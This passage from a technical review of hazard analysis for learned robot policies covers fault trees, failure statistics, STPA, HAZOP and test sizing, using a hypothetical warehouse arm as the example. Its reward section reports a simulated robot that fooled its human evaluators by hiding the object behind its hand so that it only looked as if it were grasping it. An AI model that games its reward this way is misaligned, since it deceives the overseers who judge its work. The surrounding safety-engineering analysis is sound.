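A policy that receives only the current observation has no record of its earlier attempts. If a grasp misses and the box stays where it was, the next image looks much like the last one, so the policy may repeat the same miss until time runs out. It may also continue as if the grasp had worked, moving the empty gripper to the worker and opening it there.

Yu and Qiu call these failures repetition loops and state mismatch. π0.5 failed in 35 of 80 attempts, and Yu and Qiu recorded repetition loops in 32 of those failures and state mismatch in 16. Their method calls for one label per failed attempt, but these counts add up to 48, so some attempts have both labels and the counts do not show which problem came first.

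### Reward without safety

Policies trained by trial and error learn whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour the designers did not intend. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched video clips of a simulated robot and rewarded the ones that seemed to show it grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were grasping the object when it was not.

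A reward can also favour a dangerous motion. Suppose, for illustration, that the warehouse policy loses 1 point for every second a delivery takes, and passing close to the worker's hand saves 2 seconds. If the close route hits the hand once in 100 deliveries and the penalty for each collision is 50 points, the route gains 2 points per delivery and loses an average of 0.5, so training would favour it. The collision penalty would have to exceed 200 points to reverse this, and even then the policy would need enough simulated collisions to learn from.

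Training a policy with a reward for completing tasks does not necessarily make it robust either. Fei and colleagues tested RIPT-VLA, which its developers had trained further with such a reward. It succeeded in 58.3% of rollouts with a moved camera and 36.7% with a changed starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained by imitation, succeeded in 59.7% and 37.2%.

### How often each type occurs

The most common failure type depends heavily on the task. The table compares four studies that labelled failures, including *Failing Forward* (2026), which examined a single task.

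| Study | Failures labelled | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 629 by π0.5, in simulation | Wrong placement 31%, wrong object 30%, collision 15% |
| *Failing Forward* | 424 on one task | Failed grasp (more than half), no action 23%, wrong object 5% |
| Tien-Smith and colleagues, choosing by position | 79 on a real arm | Wrong object 94% |
| Tien-Smith and colleagues, counting objects | 150 on a real arm | No action 99% |
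| Yu and Qiu | 35 by π0.5, on a real arm | Unstable grasp 91%, repetition loop 91%, state mismatch 46% |

These percentages are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often a robot will fail. Li and colleagues also collected a fixed number of failures from each task, which gives rare failures more weight than they would have in use.

### Working parts and repeated failures

After any of these failures, a technician might find nothing to repair. The robot's motion during the failure can also look normal. Seligmann and colleagues note that a policy may produce smooth actions in a situation unlike its training data. An arm that picks up the wrong box moves much as it would when picking up the right one.

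Policy failures also tend to recur under the same conditions. All three policies in the tests by Tien-Smith and colleagues failed every one of 150 counting trials with new combinations. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a paper on training flying robots to handle objects, reports failures concentrated on particular items. A reward-trained policy failed to pick up sugar boxes in 50% of attempts and bowls in 21%, while an imitation-trained policy failed in 36% and 20%. Every robot that runs the same network shares such a weakness, so a fault tree cannot treat these failures as independent. But engineers can reproduce a recurring failure and check whether retraining has removed it.

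### Harm to people

Almost all of these studies measure whether the robot completed its task. The collisions that Li and colleagues counted took place in simulated kitchens and study rooms with no people present. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do. To convert a published failure rate into an injury rate for the warehouse robot, an owner would therefore also need to know how often a failure brings the arm into contact with a person, and how hard the contact is.

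Accident investigations could supply some of this information, but one well-documented example involves a car with separate perception and planning software, not an arm run by a single learned policy. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board concluded that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

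## Why fault trees and failure mode analysis fall short for learned policies

The warehouse arm's fault tree has two causes of wrong motion, a drive fault and an encoder fault. An analyst could simply add the learned policy as a third. Suppose the policy makes one dangerous motion in 1,000 handovers, meaning a motion that would hit the worker if nothing stopped the arm, and the robot performs 20 handovers an hour. These numbers are illustrative. The policy then makes 0.02 dangerous motions per hour, almost 700 times the combined rate of the two hardware faults. If the protective stop fails independently, with the earlier probability of $2.01\times10^{-4}$, the rate of strikes is

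$$(3\times10^{-5} + 0.02) \times 2.01\times10^{-4} \approx 4\times10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

Hardware faults alone gave a rate of about $6\times10^{-9}$ per hour, so a thousand robots running day and night would hit someone about every 19 years. Adding the policy shortens that to about every ten days. But the calculation treats the policy as if it were a drive or an encoder, and most of the assumptions behind that are wrong.

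### Parts and their failure modes

Engineers know how a shoulder encoder works, so they can list its failure modes: it can read high, read low, jitter, freeze or stop sending a signal. A policy network has billions of parameters, and none of them has a separate function whose failure engineers could list. Zeller says in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens presentation, that safety assurance is hard for AI partly because people cannot easily break a network down into blocks they understand.

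A team can instead treat the whole network as one part and list the kinds of wrong output. Burton does this for a network that detects pedestrians, giving a weakness in the network, a cause and possible countermeasures for each class of error. "Lack of generalization" is listed as the weakness behind missed pedestrians, false detections and incorrect classifications. That is probably correct, but it does not tell an engineer which pedestrians the network will miss.

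*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists twelve failure modes for AI systems in general, including unsafe actions and brittleness under small changes to the input. The list works as a checklist of controls. For unsafe actions, it suggests an independent gate that checks each action before it takes effect. It has no severity, occurrence or detection ratings, so a team cannot use it to rank risks as in an ordinary FMEA. A team could act on a more specific entry for the warehouse policy, such as "steers toward a brown glove", but would write it only if someone had already thought that gloves might cause a failure.

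### What counts as a failure

Since nobody can specify the correct output of a learned policy for every input, Burton writes the requirement as a contract. For every input $i$ that meets a set of assumptions $A$, the output $M(i)$ must meet a guarantee $G$:

$$\forall i: \; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For the arm, the assumption might be that the camera can see the worker's hands, and the guarantee might be that the gripper moves no faster than 0.1 m per second within 15 cm of a hand. Engineers could check this with a motion-capture system, without defining the ideal way to pick up a box.

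Wording such a contract takes work. Burton's example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road. It would have to define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian can be and still require detection, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. The arm's contract would have to specify whether a gloved hand half behind a box counts as visible. If the contract assumes bare hands, the glove accident falls outside it and does not count as a failure.

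### A failure rate that belongs to the warehouse

A network does not wear out, and if its weights are fixed and it does no random sampling, it always gives the same output for the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines its failure probability through the inputs it receives:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

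Here $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Many VLAs sample their motions at random, so $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ becomes the probability of getting $x$ wrong, but the result still depends on $\Pr(x)$.

Suppose workers wear brown gloves in 2% of handovers and the policy makes a dangerous motion in 5% of those. That alone accounts for the one dangerous motion in 1,000. If workers wear the gloves in half of all handovers during a cold week, the rate rises to 25 in 1,000, even though the network is unchanged. Burton notes that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs in a complex setting, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The failure rates of drives and encoders also vary with conditions, but they would not rise 25-fold because workers wore different gloves.

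Road tests show how irregular such failures can be. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The count covers all exits from autonomous mode rather than crashes, so most were probably not dangerous. If these events had occurred independently, at a rate per mile that changed smoothly, the monthly counts would have had about the variance of a Poisson distribution. The counts for Cruise and Zoox were close to that variance, but Waymo's had twice as much and Pony AI's three times. After allowing for the extra variance, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement at Waymo from no change.

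### Independence

With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of the scanner's channel failures affect both channels. Two copies of the same deterministic network given the same image make every mistake together, so their beta factor is 1. A second copy would protect against a broken computer but not against the mistake with the glove.

Training a second network on different data might help, but it is hard to establish how much. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made a similar objection to running several separately written versions of a program. Designers assumed the versions would fail independently, but no practical experiment could confirm this at the very low failure rates they wanted to claim.

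The same dependence exists across a fleet. Encoder faults in 100 robots would be scattered over months or years. If the warehouse switches to brown gloves one Monday, the change exposes the same weakness in all 100 robots that morning. With the numbers above, each robot makes about one dangerous motion an hour, so the fleet would make about 100 in the first hour. A fault tree for one robot gives the average rate but does not show this clustering, which leaves the owner little time to react.

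The calculated strike rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ per hour depends most heavily on the assumption that the policy and the protective stop fail independently. A worker taking a box has to stand more than 80 cm from the base, because otherwise the scanner would already have stopped the arm. Even a working scanner will therefore not trigger during a handover. If nothing else stops the arm, the strike rate is close to 0.02 per hour, or one strike every 50 hours for each robot, which is about 5,000 times the calculated rate.

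### Failure rates after an update

A replacement drive of the same model should fail about as often as the old one, but a retrained policy is effectively a new part and can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. In the simulated tests described earlier, training π0.5 on rescues helped it recover from failures but made it succeed less often from a normal start.

An update can also weaken the protection around a policy that has itself become safer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate program without machine learning used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. The team saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the runs with the braking program active and measured its coverage,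 the share of crashes it prevented. The strike calculation for the arm has the same form as theirs:

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{crash rate without monitor} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

The table compares the second and fifth versions in heavy vehicle traffic.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
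| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The extra training cut the network's own crashes by 26%, but the complete car crashed 18% more often. The newer network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct. With the monitor active, the fifth version did worse than the second at all four traffic levels, though only slightly at the easiest. An engineer who kept the old coverage figure would have underestimated the newer car's average crash rate by 39%.

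These simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real product, and their monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. Even so, an engineer who updates the policy cannot reuse the old figure for the monitor without testing the two together again.

### The precedent of conventional software

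Conventional software never fitted the classical methods either. It does not wear out, every copy has the same bugs, and an update can change any part of its behavior. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a program whose probability of failure in a 10-hour flight must not exceed $10^{-9}$. Its mean time to failure would be $10^{10}$ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only "relatively modest" reliability can be justified scientifically.

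Pai explains that fault trees for aircraft omit errors in conventional software. Instead, each program gets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously its developers have to work and rises with the severity of the harm that a failure could cause. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, however, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

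Some software practices carry over to learned policies. Reviews and version control can catch mislabelled demonstrations or a robot that loads the wrong weights, but they are much less help with weaknesses in the trained model. In conventional code, a developer can trace a requirement to particular lines and correct a mistake there. If a learned policy fails because of brown gloves, there is no written requirement about them to trace and no line in the network to correct.

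A careful programmer can hope to remove every known bug before release, but the developer of a learned policy expects some wrong outputs even when training goes as planned, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. Burton concludes that safety arguments for machine learning will need statistics on the remaining failures, unlike earlier practice for software.

### Deriving a limit for an aircraft sign detector

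Pai shows how to set such a limit, using an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi toward a No Entry sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. Contrary to normal practice, Pai includes the network in the fault tree, which sets a limit of $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight for missed signs. An average flight meets two signs, so the limit for each is $2\times10^{-4}$. This is lenient by aviation standards because the pilots are also looking for the signs.

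The system misses a sign if the network fails on 7 or more of the 12 images. If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the budget at $p \approx 0.124$. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss at most 10% of images. At that rate, the probability of missing a sign would be about $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the budget of one missed sign in 5,000.

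The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the misses are independent. The 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, a fraction of a second apart. If the network misses either all 12 or none, the probability of missing the sign is 0.1, which is 500 times the budget. The system can exceed the budget even if the misses are less strongly correlated. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and the network misses 9.1% of images of the other signs. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement, but the system misses about 1% of signs, which is 50 times the budget.

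Pai acknowledges that the condition of independent trials "is not met", because the images form a correlated series and the network responds to each in a fixed way. Pai argues that the binomial model is only used to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated images. One of these requirements is that the system miss fewer than $2\times10^{-4}$ of signs. This is a fair defence of using the method to choose a design target, but the 10% figure offers no assurance by itself, because the network with the faded signs would meet it and still miss too many signs.

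The warehouse arm has a worse problem than the sign detector. Its policy chooses a new motion every 0.4 seconds from successive views of the same glove, so its errors are also correlated, and the arm moves without waiting for a vote.

### How many tests are enough

To check the miss rate per image, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average measured on a sample is likely to be from the true one. For a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, the number of samples needed is

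$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets $\epsilon$ at 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and $\delta$ at 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. Pai calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data. But the samples have to be independent. If engineers collect 12 images from each approach, and those 12 tend to succeed or fail together, 26,393 images may provide little more information than 2,200 independent ones.

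A simpler rule applies when a test produces no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show directly that the aircraft system misses fewer than $2\times10^{-4}$ of signs, engineers would need 15,000 separate approaches without a miss. This test requires no assumption about how the 12 images relate to one another.

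| Claim | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Aircraft system misses fewer than 1 sign in 5,000 | 15,000 approaches |
| Arm makes fewer than 1 dangerous motion in 1,000 handovers | 3,000 handovers |
| Policy is no more dangerous than the arm's hardware (3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour) | 2,000,000 handovers |

The second test takes 150 hours at 20 handovers an hour, and engineers could run it with a dummy hand. Butler and Finelli's argument concerned failure rates below $10^{-7}$ per hour, but a policy that errs once in 1,000 handovers fails often enough to measure easily. The third test takes 100,000 hours, or about six weeks for 100 robots working around the clock. A large company could run it, but would have to start again after every update, and a single dangerous motion would invalidate the claim.

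The trials must also resemble real use. Three thousand handovers to the same bare dummy hand would not reveal the problem with gloves. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) aims to use test data more efficiently by estimating how often small changes to known images make a classifier fail, then weighting each result by how likely such images are in operation. But it estimates those weights from data already collected, so an object missing from that data would get almost no weight.

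### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for accidents in which nothing breaks. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and uses the same chain as Burton, in which a triggering condition exposes a functional insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the insufficiency can lie in the system's specification as well as in its performance.

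ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, but its terms fit the warehouse robot well. The network's poor handling of brown gloves is an insufficiency of performance, and the 80 cm stopping zone around an arm that reaches 1 m is an insufficiency of specification. The glove accident requires both. Its triggering condition is a gloved hand within reach of the gripper while the worker's feet are outside the zone. An owner who thinks in these terms can see that changing the zone is an option, as well as retraining the network.

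The standard is less helpful for finding triggering conditions. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that it lists scenario factors to consider but gives no concrete method for identifying new ones. They propose using a probabilistic model and statistical tests to select scenes, which experts then examine for possible triggers. The experts' suggestions go into the model for another round of tests. This narrows the search, but it can only start from recorded scenes.

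### Component fault trees

Analysts can extend fault trees to include these conditions. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, with inputs for failures that arrive from other components and outputs for those it passes on. Software joins the small trees into one for the whole system, and a team can reuse a component's tree in another design. Zeller adds a new kind of basic event called a deficiency, which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. The minimal cut sets can then contain broken parts and deficiencies.

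Siemens tried this on a small rover that brakes automatically. The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and combines the results. The analysts used the cut sets to look for places where a protective measure was missing. On the warehouse arm, such a tree would contain a cut set that the hardware tree lacked:

```
Gripper strikes hand  (AND)
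├─ Policy steers toward a gloved hand   deficiency
└─ Worker's feet are outside the zone   deficiency
```

Neither event involves a fault. The team could see from the tree that a better scanner or a second brake would not prevent this accident.

Zeller had no way to quantify the deficiencies but suggested that Bayesian networks might help. An analyst could estimate the probability of the glove event from trials, but it would change with the season and with every update to the policy. The tree also depends on analysts to name each deficiency, so it would show the consequences of the gloves only to a team that already knew about them.

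### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the events that point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing fault trees with these networks. Unlike fault trees, they allow starting events to depend on each other, events to have more than two states, and causes to produce their effects only some of the time.

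Their main example is a car with two sensors that detect other road users. In the fault tree, traffic density affects only the second sensor, and occlusion, where one object hides another, affects only the first. In the causal network, dense traffic also makes occlusion more likely, so it can weaken both sensors. The estimated influence of heavy occlusion on missed objects is about 30% higher in the causal network than in the fault tree, a difference the team attributes to traffic density.

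Causal networks can also prevent a bad repair. In a second example, a camera's miss rate depends on brightness and weather. The published probabilities imply that the camera misses 4.8% of objects in bright conditions and 5.3% in medium ones. The rate is lower in bright conditions because they mostly occur in sunshine, when objects are easier to detect. If every object were bright and the weather stayed the same, the camera would miss 5.9%, compared with 5.1% at medium brightness. An engineer who saw only the first two rates might brighten every image and make detection worse. In the team's calculation, a step that brightened the images raised the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one that moved them toward medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

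The differences are small, and the team used synthetic data designed to resemble a real system. Filling in the tables for a real robot would take far more data. If a policy error depends on four conditions with three states each, its table has 81 rows, and the rare combinations that matter most for safety would have the fewest examples. Gansch and colleagues also prefer experts to draw the arrows, because software that learns them from data may mistake a correlation for a cause. But experts might miss a relevant condition, such as the colour of the gloves, even if they include lighting, box size and the worker's position.

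## Hazard analysis methods adapted to learned policies

Hazard analysis of a robot with a learned policy has to cover the policy's commands as well as the robot's parts, and engineers already had methods for this. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not any part has failed. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they look for departures from the designers' intent. Researchers have since adapted both to learned policies.

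### STPA on the warehouse arm

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem and gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 m above the surface. No part had failed, because the sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software followed its requirements, which did not mention the false signals.

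*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) lists four steps for STPA: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a worker, and then the hazards that could lead to those losses under worst-case environmental conditions. For the warehouse arm, one hazard is a gripper moving fast near a hand, and another is a box in mid-air that neither the gripper nor the worker is holding. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that either the gripper or the worker must always have hold of the box. Bas (2022), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, explains that each hazard is linked to its losses, so a reader can trace any later result back to them.

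The second step is a model of who or what controls the robot, and with what information.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager | Work rules, new policy versions | Incident reports |
| Worker | Written instruction, emergency stop | Sight of the arm |
| Policy | Joint targets, open or close gripper | Camera images, joint angles |
| Joint controller | Motor currents | Joint angles |
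| Safety controller | Protective stop | Scanner distances |

People belong in this model because their decisions can also be unsafe control actions. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* gives an example from an analysis of a generic collaborative robot. If nobody trains an operator, they may not recognise the robot's cues or know which areas are safe. The training might be missed because nobody noticed it was needed, as can happen with a new employee.

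In the third step, analysts identify when each control action would be dangerous in any of four ways. The table shows the results for two of the arm's control actions.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Policy opens the gripper | Safety controller stops the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Worker pulls on the box and the gripper stays closed | Hand is near the gripper, but the worker's feet are outside the 80 cm zone |
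| Provided | Nobody is holding the box | Arm is pressing a hand against the shelf, and the stop keeps it there |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Worker has touched the box but not taken its weight | Gripper has already reached the hand |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Gripper opens halfway and the box catches on it | Stop ends while the worker is still within reach |

The first row includes the missing stop from the drift and glove accidents, which the fault tree left out. STPA requires the analyst to ask when failing to stop would be dangerous, which makes the gap between the stopping zone and the arm's reach much easier to notice.

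### A dropped box with no broken part

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could occur. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides a controller into a process model, which holds the controller's beliefs about what it controls, and a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs to choose actions. The lander's process model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground.

Suppose the camera shows the worker's hands around a box, and the policy sends eight targets that end with the gripper opening. The arm takes 0.4 seconds to execute them. During that time the worker lets go to get a better grip, the gripper opens as planned, and the box lands on the worker's foot. The camera, the network and the gripper have all worked normally. The control structure shows that the policy receives no information about whether the worker or the arm is carrying the weight of the box.

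The analysts can turn this scenario into a constraint, for example that the gripper must not open until the worker carries at least 80% of the weight. A simple program could enforce this using a force sensor in the wrist. For a 2 kg box, it would block the release command until the load on the gripper falls from about 20 N to 4 N. The program is a new controller, so it needs its own row in the analysis. If its sensor reads too high, the gripper will stay closed while the worker pulls.

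### HAZOP and its robot version

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants. Analysts combine each quantity in the process with guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "late", and ask what each combination would mean. For example, "more" temperature means overheating. For the warehouse arm, "more" gripper speed means the gripper hits too hard, and a "late" stop means the arm stops after contact. "Other than" applied to "reach for the box" means the arm reaches for something else, possibly a person's hand.

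Choosing what to combine with the guide words is difficult for a robot that works with people. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes these items from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. The diagrams show the robot's purpose, the messages and physical contacts it exchanges with people, and its possible modes. One example is a robot that helps patients stand up, where the robot must be in front of the patient before the task starts. Combining this condition with "no" gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position and could fall. The task has nine conditions, and combining each with six guide words gives 54 deviations to consider.

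Guiochet reports results for three robots, each analysed by a different person in less than half a month of work. The table totals the deviations from the task descriptions and the message diagrams.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations interpreted | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm on a mobile base, able to hand objects to a worker | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Walking aid | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
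| Arm on a mobile base that carries boxes of parts | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

The two mobile arms do similar work, but one analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 45% of the deviations and the other for 6%. Differences between the robots may explain part of this gap, but the gap suggests that the number of meaningful deviations depends heavily on the analyst. The hazard lists are a better measure of the result because many deviations lead to the same hazard.

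HAZOP-UML's diagrams and tables do not explicitly include conditions such as lighting, which Guiochet notes could change the deviations and their consequences. This limitation matters for learned policies. The colour of a glove is another such condition. The method also leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electric shock, which existing standards cover.

### The missing explanation

With STPA, an analyst can identify "opens the gripper too early" as an unsafe action of the policy, but cannot read the reason from the network's parameters. The operators in the demonstrations may have opened the gripper as soon as a hand touched the box, the box may have hidden the worker's fingers, or the policy may have failed to distinguish a glove from the shelf. Each cause requires a different repair, and STPA alone cannot identify the cause or estimate how often the gripper will open too early.

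Even the list of control actions is less clear than in a conventional design, because the warehouse policy outputs joint targets, none of which is labelled "move toward the hand". *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst who tried to examine every combination of situation and action would soon have too many to compute.

The constraint on the gripper is still useful because the program that enforces it works regardless of what causes the network to open the gripper. But an owner who wants to know whether the policy is safe enough, or how to improve it, also needs tests.

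### Testing each phase of a mission

RL-STPA adapts STPA to policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. It keeps STPA's first step, identifying losses and hazards, but divides the mission into phases instead of using a control structure. The team tests the trained policy separately in each phase, adds disturbances such as sensor noise, delays or wind, and looks for unsafe actions in the recorded motion. The team then uses the results to limit where the robot may operate and to change its training, and repeats the cycle.

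Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone had to fly around a tree to a point on the other side. The table gives its success rates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated for 20 rollouts at each wind speed. The paper states that number for the tests without wind and at 9 m per second, and it is an assumption for the other speeds.

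| Wind, m per second | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 | 40% | 19–64% |

The drop between still air and 9 m per second is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the difference between 9 and 18 m per second could easily be. The team's weakest conclusion is that the drone is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. With one failure in 20 rollouts, the true failure rate could be as high as 25%.

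The recorded paths also showed that the drone came closer to obstacles than the required minimum of 0.25 m, which the team had listed as a hazard. This happened even without wind, when every rollout succeeded, so the success rate did not reveal it. That result is hard to reconcile with the judgement that the drone was safe under those conditions.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. This describes what the drone did but not why the network produced those manoeuvres, and they acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures rather than causes. They then added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the retraining results for a later paper, so the study does not show whether the full cycle makes a policy safer.

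Suppose the team applies the method to the warehouse arm by dividing a handover into reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing, and testing each phase under five disturbances at three strengths. That makes 60 conditions, or 1,200 rollouts at 20 per condition. To support the earlier limit of one dangerous motion in 1,000 attempts, the team would need 3,000 rollouts without such a motion in each condition, or 180,000 in total. The tests would cover brown gloves only if the team had included glove colour as a disturbance.

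### Analysing the training as well

Mistakes in a learned policy often begin in its training, which most analyses leave out. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Six of the papers concerned collaborative or mobile robots. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none looked inside the learned component.

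The same team proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, that also treats the developers as controllers. Designing a reward, choosing training settings and releasing a model become control actions that can be unsafe. In their example of a network that brakes a car automatically, one unsafe action is designing a reward that leaves out a secondary goal. For the warehouse, an analyst could add "manager introduces new gloves before the developer has tested them". A simple remedy is a rule that the manager must ask first, which can be applied without understanding the network.

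DeepSTPA also has entries for individual network layers. One describes a filter that covers too large an area of the image and so loses detail. An engineer could use such entries as a design checklist, but not to identify which layer caused a particular mistake. Qi and colleagues rate their method as more comprehensive than STPA, but slower and more complex. Their comparison table contains only verbal ratings, with no count of hazards.

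HILLS applies the same idea to HAZOP. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues divide the analysis into three levels, which cover the whole system, the development of the learned model, and the inside of the model. They add guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for deliberate attacks. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. At the system level, they apply "no" to the camera's data. Having no data makes the vehicle's path erratic, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. At the development level, they apply "wrong" to the labels. Wrong labels make the detector less accurate, and checking the labels could prevent this.

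For the warehouse arm, applying the guide word "incomplete" to the demonstrations would prompt the team to ask what the training data lacks. The team would still have to make its own list of clothing worn in the warehouse, which could then reveal that gloves are missing from the demonstrations.

Linking the levels is harder. A labelling error matters for safety only if it changes what the vehicle does. The team suggests using matching guide words at different levels as clues to such links, but concedes that choosing guide words is "quite subjective", so the clues work only when analysts pick the same ones. The team also sketches a Bayesian network for calculating the links, but its probabilities are illustrative.

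### Hazards in open-ended instructions

STPA and HAZOP need a description of what the robot does, whereas a VLA may accept any written instruction. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to derive safety requirements from the instruction itself. It first picks out the people, objects and actions, then looks up physical properties for each in a set of rules written by experts. Next, it prompts the language model to work out how up to three of these properties could combine to cause harm. Finally, it writes a requirement based on the resulting scenario, the robot's capabilities and safety standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

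One instruction is to deliver hot soup while a child is playing nearby. Under the rules, children are unpredictable and deliveries must stay stable. From these rules, the language model derives a scenario in which the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The resulting requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

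The scenario is useful because analysts can easily overlook an injury caused by the protective measure itself. However, the requirement creates a new conflict, because gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 12.5 cm to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², but 50 cm at 1 m/s². An engineer would also have to lower the robot's speed or put a lid on the soup.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler ways of prompting the model. For revealing rare or hidden risks, ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for a plain prompt and 5.3 for a prompt that required step-by-step physical reasoning. The reviewers complained that the step-by-step prompt produced repetitive results, in one case six variations of the same slipping risk. A language model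 judge gave scores about 1.5 points higher than the reviewers did.

These scores measure how good the scenarios look to a reader, not how many real hazards ARGOS would miss. Measuring missed hazards would require a robot with a known accident history or an independent hazard list. The team presents ARGOS as an assistant for experts rather than a replacement.

### Comparisons between methods

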